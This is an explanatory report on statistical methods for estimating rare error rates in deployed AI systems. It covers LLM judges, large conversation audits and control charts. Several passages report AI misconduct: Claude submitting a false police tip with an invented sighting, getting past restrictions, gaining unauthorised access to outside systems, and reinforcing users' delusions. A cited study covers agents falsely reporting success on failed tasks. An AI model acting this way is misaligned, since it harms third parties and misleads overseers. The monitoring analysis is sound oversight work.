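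For example, a classifier might put 2% of outputs in a risky stratum, where 4% are wrong, compared with 0.02% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.02%, or about 0.1%. Labelling 7,000 risky outputs and 24,000 others would estimate this rate about as precisely as labelling a simple random sample of 96,000. The estimate has to weight each stratum's error rate by its share of all outputs. The sample would contain about 285 errors, and simply dividing 285 by 31,000 would give 0.9%, about nine times the true rate.

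Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from the company's safety models, and the estimate corrects for those unequal chances. Dobi and colleagues report that this made violations 6 to 11 times more common in the sample. Every item has some chance of selection, including new items without a score, so a poor risk score widens the interval but does not bias the estimate.

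Two-stage screening differs in that people or a better judge label only what the first stage flags. In the example, labelling only the risky 2% would give an overall rate of 0.08% and miss a fifth of the errors. If errors in the other 98% then became five times as common, the true rate would rise to almost 0.18% while the measured rate stayed at 0.08%.

Real screens can miss far more than a fifth of errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested methods for detecting when AI agents reported success on tasks they had failed. When each method could flag 10% of the agents' runs, the best LLM judge caught 13% of the false reports, compared with about 10% expected from flagging runs at random. A simple statistical detector caught 72%. To learn what a screen misses, a deployer has to label a random sample of the outputs that passed it.

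### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A judge can make mistakes, so the share of sampled outputs it flags must be adjusted to estimate the error rate. Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gives a way to make the adjustment. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of faulty outputs it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged.

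The flagged outputs are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

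Suppose 0.5% of 100,000 outputs are faulty, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity reviews them all. The judge flags 450 of the 500 faulty outputs and 995 (1%) of the 99,500 acceptable ones. The flagged rate is therefore 1.445%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 69% of the flags are false. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005.

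The corrected estimate matches the true rate only because the specificity is exactly right. If the deployer assumed a specificity of 98.5%, the estimate would be (0.01445 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.985 − 1), or −0.06%, which is impossible. Assuming 99.5% would give 1.06%, twice the true rate. Checking the judge on 1,000 acceptable outputs wouldn't rule out either value, because the interval for its specificity would run from about 98.4% to 99.6%.

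Dobi and colleagues point out that when violations are rare, the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity) causes most of the bias, so sensitivity matters much less. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of only 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Existing judges often have much higher false positive rates. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented academic references, calculates that if 2% of references were false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

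A negative estimate is a useful warning. Ausvet, which provides an online calculator for animal-disease surveys, notes that such a result is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates on one dataset fell below zero because the specificity was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, sets negative estimates to zero, which happens whenever the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. A reader who saw only the zero might conclude that no pairs were similar.

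The interval therefore has to include uncertainty about the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the correction to LLM judges and give the approximate variance. Written for error rates, it is

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

The flagged rate f is the share of n machine-labeled outputs that were flagged, and p is the corrected error rate. People checked m₁ faulty outputs to estimate the sensitivity, se, and m₀ acceptable outputs to estimate the specificity, sp. The 95% interval is p plus or minus about 1.96 times the square root of its variance. More machine labels reduce only the variance that comes from estimating f. When errors are rare, most of the variance usually comes from estimating sp, and only more human checks of acceptable outputs will reduce that part.

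### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines a few human labels with many machine labels, but it doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels a large random sample. On a smaller random sample, both the judge and people label every output, and the gap between them corrects the large sample:

estimated rate = flagged rate in large sample − (flagged rate − human error rate in small sample)

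The judge might flag 1.445% of the large sample. In a small sample of 20,000 outputs, it might flag 300 (1.5%) while people find 106 errors (0.53%). The judge would then overstate the rate by 0.97 percentage points, so the estimated error rate would be 1.445% − 0.97%, or 0.475%.

PPI is unbiased however poor the judge is, but a poor judge adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

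estimated rate = human error rate in small sample + λ × (flagged rate in large sample − flagged rate in small sample)

A weight of 0 leaves the judge out, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. For the judge in this example, the best weight is about 0.31, which gives 0.513%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that a suitable weight guarantees the variance is no larger than with human labels alone.

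Researchers disagree about which correction to prefer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues reply that PPI becomes biased if the human-labelled outputs differ in kind from the rest, whereas Rogan-Gladen does not, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A deployer can usually avoid this bias by choosing outputs for human labelling at random from current logs, so PPI++ seems the better default.

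Neither method saves as much human work as one might hope when errors are rare. The table applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to the example above, with a true rate of 0.5% and a target of ±0.1 percentage points. It assumes machine labels are free and unlimited. The last row uses the stratified sampling formula, with the judge's flagged and unflagged outputs as the two strata.

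| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 19,100 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 50,000 |
| PPI | 39,800 |
| PPI++ | 13,800 |
| People label separate samples of flagged and unflagged outputs | 3,200 |

With this judge, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI require more human labels than using no judge, and PPI++ requires only 28% fewer. Raising the judge's specificity to 99.9% would cut the number of labels required for PPI++ to about 5,000, while raising its sensitivity to 100% would cut it only to 12,800.

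The judge is most useful for selecting outputs for people to review. The 3,200 labels in the last row would cover about 740 flagged outputs and 2,460 unflagged ones. That total is optimistic, because the unflagged sample would contain only about one missed error, and a sample with none would suggest that the judge misses no errors. A cautious deployer would label several times as many unflagged outputs.

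Newer methods also let people stop labelling as soon as the interval is narrow enough, and the interval remains valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines with 616 human labels, while the best existing method needed 742. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation and the interval was ten percentage points wide, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work for an error that affects one output in a thousand.

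### How LLM judges go wrong

Developers often validate a judge by how frequently it agrees with people, which is a poor test when errors are rare. If 0.5% of outputs are faulty, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 99.5% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, will be zero. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every model.

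False alarms cause the most work in practice. MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, had LLM judges check the tools' outputs for faults such as false claims and excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that a second model failed to confirm 94% of about 140,000 flags. On a set of test cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct. The judges could also change without warning. When a vendor upgraded one judge's model, the measured pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

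MagicSchool raised the share of correct flags from 0.6% to 49%, partly by running a judge several times and counting a failure only if every run agreed. It also rewrote the rubrics, and six of the 21 judges now ignore a fault unless it dominates the whole response. That rule makes sense for a queue of cases for analysts to read, but it could be a mistake when measuring diffuse harm because it removes small faults from the count. The new judges still caught every case in a test set of severe failures, but Rohlfs and colleagues had written those failures to be unmistakable.

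A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. If both learned from web pages that give the wrong year for a museum's opening, the judge will mark that year as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Human labels can correct for this only if the labelers check facts against an independent source.

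Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By a standard formula, those ten are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Using a different type of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models built specifically for this kind of judging and found that the two shared many errors.

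A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model's answers it marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it magnifies any mistake about elevenfold. In one comparison that used the same calibration for both models, the corrected result ranked the worse model first with high confidence. A deployer that updates its model should therefore recheck the judge on the new model's outputs before comparing error rates.

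### The record of the social media platforms

Social media companies have for years published prevalence figures, which can reveal small changes in how often users see harmful content. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, reported that hate speech had fallen to about 0.05% of views. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put violent and graphic content at 0.20% to 0.21% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15% to 0.16% two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the increase to world events. A change of five views in 10,000 would be very hard to detect from complaints alone.

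However, some changes in these figures come from the measurement. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the Violative View Rate, which is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* attributes a slight rise in the rate in 2025 to tighter rules on gambling. In another 2025 report, quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta attributed increases in several categories largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) lists bugs in its sampling and queries, and a revision of one violent-content figure from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%. A deployer can separate a real change from the effect of a new rubric by keeping old samples and relabelling them under the new rules, as Pinterest does from time to time.

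Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found only three platforms that published prevalence (Facebook, YouTube and Snap) and noted that Facebook's exact method was unclear. In *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), the statistician Arnold Barnett called YouTube's method "thoroughly sensible", but Google paid for his review and supplied the data.

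A percentage also leaves out how much harm there was in total and how many people it reached. The NZ Herald reported that when YouTube first released its rate, it declined to give the number of views behind it. One bad view in a thousand could mean that everyone sees one occasionally or that a few people see them constantly. Facebook's outside advisers recommended extra measures modelled on crime statistics, which count victims as well as crimes, in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). Pinterest has described how it could count the users who see at least one violation a day, by sampling users first and then what each saw, but has left the full method for later work.

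## Large audits of conversations and answers

Faults in a conversation with an AI assistant can be harder to find than a social media post that breaks a written rule, because they may be spread across fifty agreeable replies that would each pass a review. To look for such faults, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, estimates how often a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, or with decisions that weren't really their own.

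### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about the world are wrong, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are or what they did afterwards, so the study rated the potential for disempowerment, which it divided into three kinds. Reality distortion potential means that the assistant could give the user false beliefs about the world. Value judgement distortion potential means that the user leaves moral judgements to the assistant. Action distortion potential means that the user has the assistant make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

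The researchers rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild reality distortion potential, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: the user treats the AI as an authority, is emotionally attached to it, depends on it, or is vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis.

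The analysis had four stages. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. Opus then wrote short descriptions of how the user and the assistant had behaved. Finally, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group.

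Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), or about 1,140 of the sample. The other two kinds were less common at the severe level, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations contained signs of severe vulnerability.

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users. They call 100 million conservative because ChatGPT alone has more than 800 million weekly users. However, the calculation applies Claude's rates to another assistant, and they expect rates to differ substantially between companies. The 76,000 therefore illustrates scale and isn't an estimate of the harm from any real product.

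The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development. The 8% is not directly comparable with the 0.076%, because it includes moderate as well as severe cases, and all three kinds of potential. Software development made up about 40% of use, so a simple random sample would put a large part of its labels where there is little to find, and stratifying by topic would use them better.

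According to the summaries of each group, Claude seldom invented facts in these conversations. More often it agreed with what the user already believed, or claimed to know things that nobody could know, such as what a partner was thinking. In one group, users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. These conversations often ran to 30 or 50 exchanges, and the suspicions usually grew as they went on.

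Some transcripts contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it. Sharma and colleagues think both figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never tell it so. But the classifiers for actual harm were tested on only a handful of known cases, so false alarms could also have inflated the figures.

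### Why complaints would not have revealed it

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of disempowerment potential. A deployer who investigated only the conversations rated thumbs down would have been less likely to find these conversations than one who picked rated conversations at random.

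The ratings also depended on whether users recognised the harm. Conversations scored above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when the user had acted against their own values. A deployer relying on complaints might therefore have found the people who regretted sending a message but missed those who now believed that the police were following them.

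The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. They may have liked the warmth or length of the answers and cared little about the agreement. The finding still matters for training because developers use human ratings to build preference models, which score a new model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. In a test on 360 artificial prompts, Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose the best of up to 32 answers. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed, so at least on those prompts, choosing answers this way neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it.

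### How far to trust the 0.076%

With 1.5 million conversations, chance has little effect on the result. A 95% interval that allows only for sampling would run from about 0.072% to 0.080%. The judge's accuracy matters far more, and Sharma and colleagues tested it on just 50 conversations. A person rated each conversation on the seven scales, giving 350 labels. Opus chose the same level for 74% of them and was within one level for 96%.

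The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. On a four-level scale, a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human rating whenever that rating was none, mild or moderate. The headline rate counts only severe cases, so a judge that rated moderate cases as severe could inflate it considerably while still scoring 100% on this measure.

Correcting the 0.076% for judge error would require knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity at the severe level, and 50 conversations are too few to estimate either precisely. Opus rated 1,140 of the 110,233 screened conversations, about 1%, as severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, about half of the 1,140 would be false alarms. Even if a test of 50 acceptable conversations produced no false alarms, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

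The researchers tested the screening stage more thoroughly, running both the screener and the full classifier on 5,000 conversations. The screener discarded about 12% of those that the classifier rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. If the screener missed severe reality distortion at the same rate, the 0.076% estimate would rise to about 0.086%, a small change compared with the possible effect of false alarms. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

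### Clio and the cost of privacy

The grouping in the final stage follows Clio, a tool that Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2024 to study Claude's use without reading users' conversations. A language model first describes each conversation in general terms. Another model then converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers.

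A standard method called k-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It starts with a centre for each group, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A language model then summarises each group, using typical phrases but no extended quotations. Researchers work from these summaries, without anyone reading the conversations.

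The summaries let a company study material it could hardly hand to a team of reviewers, such as disclosures of abuse or suicidal thoughts. They can also expose a judge's mistakes, which a percentage alone would not reveal. One scale was supposed to detect users who treated Claude as their master, but the summaries showed that in many of the flagged conversations, users required Claude to call them "Master".

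But the summaries lose considerable detail. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some summaries misrepresented the conversations they described. A pattern that occurs in only a few conversations is also likely to be lost in a larger group. An investigator can't tell from a summary of fifty conversations exactly what Claude told one user, or whether it was wrong.

Privacy also affected the validation. The human labels came from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which differ from ordinary use. The screener discarded 78% of the rated conversations but 93% of the main sample, so the rated ones apparently contained much more personal material. A judge's error rates on one set may not hold for the other. A deployer could ask randomly selected users for permission to review their conversations, although those who agree may not be typical.

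Privacy restrictions limited the study to single conversations, so it could not show how many people were affected. The hypothetical 76,000 conversations a day could come from 76,000 different people or from 5,000 people who return many times, and these would be very different problems. Tracing what happens to one person over months requires other methods, such as panels and surveys.

### An upward trend without an explanation

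Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in rated conversations, which the company keeps longer. They classified more than 500,000 of these, dating from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time was probably not the only cause, because the rise took several months rather than happening in a sudden jump. Part of the rise came from a shift towards personal topics, but the rate also increased within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have begun to rate it.

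It's even possible that nothing got worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates the 300 complaints, only 700 rated conversations remain, and the rate rises from 5% to 7.1% with no additional harm. A deployer can avoid this problem by measuring a new random sample of all conversations every month and keeping the results after it deletes the conversations.

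### OpenAI's rates for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT's users. The last column applies the rates to 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
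| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. The share of users is three to seven times the share of messages because even people in distress send many ordinary messages. The share of messages would therefore understate a harm that depends on who is talking to the assistant.

These rates estimate how many people were in a state where a bad answer could hurt them, not how often ChatGPT gave one. OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-5 model led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in real use, but it didn't give the rate that remained. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, which is a large difference when so many people are exposed.

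Detection is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The table gives the same rate for messages with signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, even a false positive rate of 0.01% would make about half of the flags false. OpenAI published no sensitivity or specificity for its detectors, so outsiders cannot correct the rates for these errors.

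OpenAI did publish failure rates from tests on hard cases. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, and the previous version 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The resulting failure rates of 8% and 73% therefore don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The choice of cases probably also exaggerates the improvement, because a test made of one model's failures will make almost any other model look better.

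Experts don't always agree on what counts as a failure. Clinicians who judged whether responses on these subjects were acceptable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions and methods developed, and that later figures might not be directly comparable with those of October 2025.

### Searching back through logs

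A random sample will usually miss very rare events, so a deployer has to search all of its logs to find them. This search can turn up events that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such events, in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites. These included exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, and getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee.

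On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police appeal about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

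The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police first learned of it from Anthropic in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

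The police could not have filed an incident report, because the spam filter had hidden the tip from them. This one tip did little harm, but the same behaviour in a widely used product could do more. If an agent handled ten million tasks a day and submitted a false form in one out of every 100,000, it would submit 100 false forms a day, spread over so many organisations that perhaps none of them would notice a pattern.

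A log search can find incidents only in the transcripts it covers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found transcripts of tests with internet access that the scan had not covered. They included a fourth incident, from January.

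Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. When Anthropic published this result on 9 September, the false police tip had been in its logs for more than seven weeks. Perhaps the search didn't cover that test, or perhaps the tip wasn't severe enough to count, since a search designed for serious intrusions can easily miss small harms.

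A search also finds cases without measuring how often they occur. The first scan found no sign of internet access in 98% of the 481 million transcripts, so those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for an intrusion. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million would therefore probably understate how often intrusions happen when they are possible. To estimate a rate, Anthropic would need to count the tests in which an intrusion was possible and sample the transcripts that the first scan passed over.

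### Audits without logs

Journalists, researchers and charities usually have no access to a company's logs, so they have to write their own questions, put them to an assistant and mark the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest such audits. EBU (2025) reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, marked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They judged whether each answer was accurate, credited its sources properly, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

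The EBU–BBC study found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Counting minor problems as well raised the share of answers with a problem to 81%, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

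The overall figure also depends on the share of answers that comes from each assistant. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports significant issues in 76% of Gemini's answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant. The EBU and BBC trace this mainly to sourcing, where Gemini had significant issues in 72% of its answers and each of the others in less than 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 35% overall. If only one in ten of the answers people read came from Gemini, the overall rate would be about 39% instead of 45%.

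The journalists did this work in June and July 2025, and the companies have since replaced their models. The study followed a smaller one that the BBC ran alone earlier that year. The EBU and BBC saw progress in some areas between the two studies, but still concluded that assistants were not a reliable way to get the news.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used fewer questions but repeated them every day for ten weeks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its 2026 benchmark, it put 22 questions to several leading chatbots. The questions ranged from simple facts to civic subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

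Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, and several stated a rule as if it applied throughout the United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. Such an error could lead someone to miss a benefit, and they would have little reason to suspect the chatbot.

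Asking the same questions every day reveals inconsistency that a single test would miss. If a chatbot is wrong on one day in five, someone who tests it once will probably see a correct answer and conclude that it knows the subject. But repeating questions is much less informative than asking a wider range of them, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Asking 22 questions a day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.5, the formula that reduced ten judges to 3.5 would give 1,540 / (1 + 69 × 0.5), or the equivalent of about 43 answers to separate questions.

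### Why a test rate is not the rate users meet

The error rate that users experience depends on what they ask:

rate users meet = sum, over all kinds of question, of (share of real use × error rate for that kind)

An outside auditor can measure the error rates but usually has to guess the shares. In this invented example, a test has equal numbers of three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Share of the test | Share of real use | Error rate |
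|---|---|---|---|
| Long-settled facts | 33.3% | 90% | 2% |
| Recent news | 33.3% | 8% | 20% |
| Rules that differ by region | 33.3% | 2% | 40% |
| All questions | 100% | 100% | 20.7% in the test, 4.2% in real use |

The error rate on the test is about five times the rate in real use, even though every error rate in the table is correct. Auditors reasonably choose hard questions, because a test of mostly easy ones would produce few errors to learn from. But multiplying the test's error rate by the total number of answers, as the New York Times did with Google's searches, will usually exaggerate the harm.

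Full Fact's results depended on the questions it asked. The chatbots in its benchmark avoided the main civic falsehoods. But in a separate analysis that August, Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims then circulating online, and multiple models gave misinformation, even after Full Fact had published corrections.

A test can also make an assistant look better than it is. A test of single questions can't reproduce the worst conversations in the Claude study, which developed over dozens of exchanges as users built on each reply. Real users also leave out important details, misspell names and ask leading questions.

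A deployer could make outside audits more useful by publishing the share of its traffic that falls into each broad category of question. Auditors could then weight their results by real use without seeing any conversations. The weighted rate would still be wrong if the test questions in each category were harder than the ones people ask, but it would be closer than a simple average.

Fixed questions also help measure change, because a shift in what users ask can't affect the result. The unexplained trend in Claude's ratings would have been easier to interpret if Anthropic had also tested the same set of prompts every month. Full Fact plans further reports over the coming year, but it has published its questions and model answers, so a company could correct those 22 answers without improving anything else. A deployer that builds its own fixed set should keep it out of the model's training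 data.

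## Control charts for detecting a change in the error rate

A deployer that measures the error rate on a new random sample every day will get a slightly different result each time, even if the system has not changed. It needs a rule for deciding when a difference is large enough, or has lasted long enough, to investigate. Factories have used such rules, called statistical process control, for a century.

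Suppose a deployer labels 2,000 randomly sampled outputs a day. For months, about 1% of them, or 20 a day, have been faulty. Then the rate rises to 1.3%, or 26 a day. If the deployer's assistant gives 50 million answers a month, the rise adds about 5,000 errors a day.

### Ordinary variation and real changes

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, devised the control chart in the 1920s. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) dates the chart's first use, in an AT&T factory, to 1924. *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) explains the idea behind the chart with six signatures. One man wrote five of them in the same way, yet they differ slightly. The sixth looks plainly different because a colleague forged it.

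Statisticians now call the first kind of variation common-cause and the second special-cause, and the two need different remedies. At an unchanged rate of 1%, the deployer will find 27 or more errors on about two days a month. Investigating those days in particular would waste time, because nothing unusual went wrong on them. The deployer could only reduce their number by improving the system as a whole. An investigator can find and remove a special cause, such as a faulty software release.

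To tell the two apart, a chart needs a baseline, which is the error rate in a reference period, and limits around it that ordinary variation will rarely cross. The baseline needs plenty of data, because ten days of samples would leave it uncertain by about ±0.14 percentage points, nearly half the rise the deployer wants to detect.

When the government set each English hospital a target for reducing infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, it used a baseline of only one year. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes a hospital trust in Somerset that had 37 cases one year and 23 the next, which became its baseline. In the following three years it had 40, 41 and 38. The trust had probably been lucky in the baseline year, and the targets penalised it for that. A baseline that was high by chance would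 have hidden a real deterioration.

### Three kinds of chart

Shewhart's chart for proportions compares each day's error rate with fixed limits. The guide *P Chart* gives them as

limits = p₀ ± 3 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

where p₀ is the baseline and n the number of outputs sampled that day. The square root is the standard deviation, written σ, of the daily rate. Here it is 0.22 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 1.67% and the chart signals on any day with 34 or more errors. The calculation assumes correct labels; a rate corrected for an LLM judge's mistakes would vary more and need wider limits.

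Once the true rate is 1.3%, each day has about a 7% chance of producing 34 or more errors, so the chart takes about two weeks on average to signal. The lower limit, 0.33%, is also worth watching, because a sudden fall may mean either that the error rate has improved or that the judge has stopped catching errors.

The Shewhart chart is slow because it treats every day separately, so six days at 1.4% count for no more than one. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart combines the days:

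today's average = λ × today's rate + (1 − λ) × yesterday's average

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.25, today's rate gets a quarter of the weight, yesterday's three-sixteenths, and so on back. Averaging smooths out chance variation, so the limits can be narrower. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of university notes, gives their long-run values as

limits = p₀ ± L × σ × √[λ/(2 − λ)]

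With L at the usual 3, the upper limit is 1.25%. After the rise, the average is expected to cross this limit on the seventh day. The average also serves as a running estimate of the current error rate, which is easy to explain to people who don't know the statistics.

The CUSUM, or cumulative sum chart, adds up evidence of one particular change. The deployer chooses a raised rate that it wants to detect, p₁, and scores each output by how much more probable the result would be at that rate than at the baseline:

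- faulty output: ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(1.3) = +0.262
- acceptable output: ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] = ln(0.987/0.990) = −0.003

Added over 2,000 outputs, the day's score is 0.2654 × errors − 6.07. It is positive on days with 23 or more errors and negative on the rest. The chart then follows the rule

CUSUM today = max(0, CUSUM yesterday + today's score)

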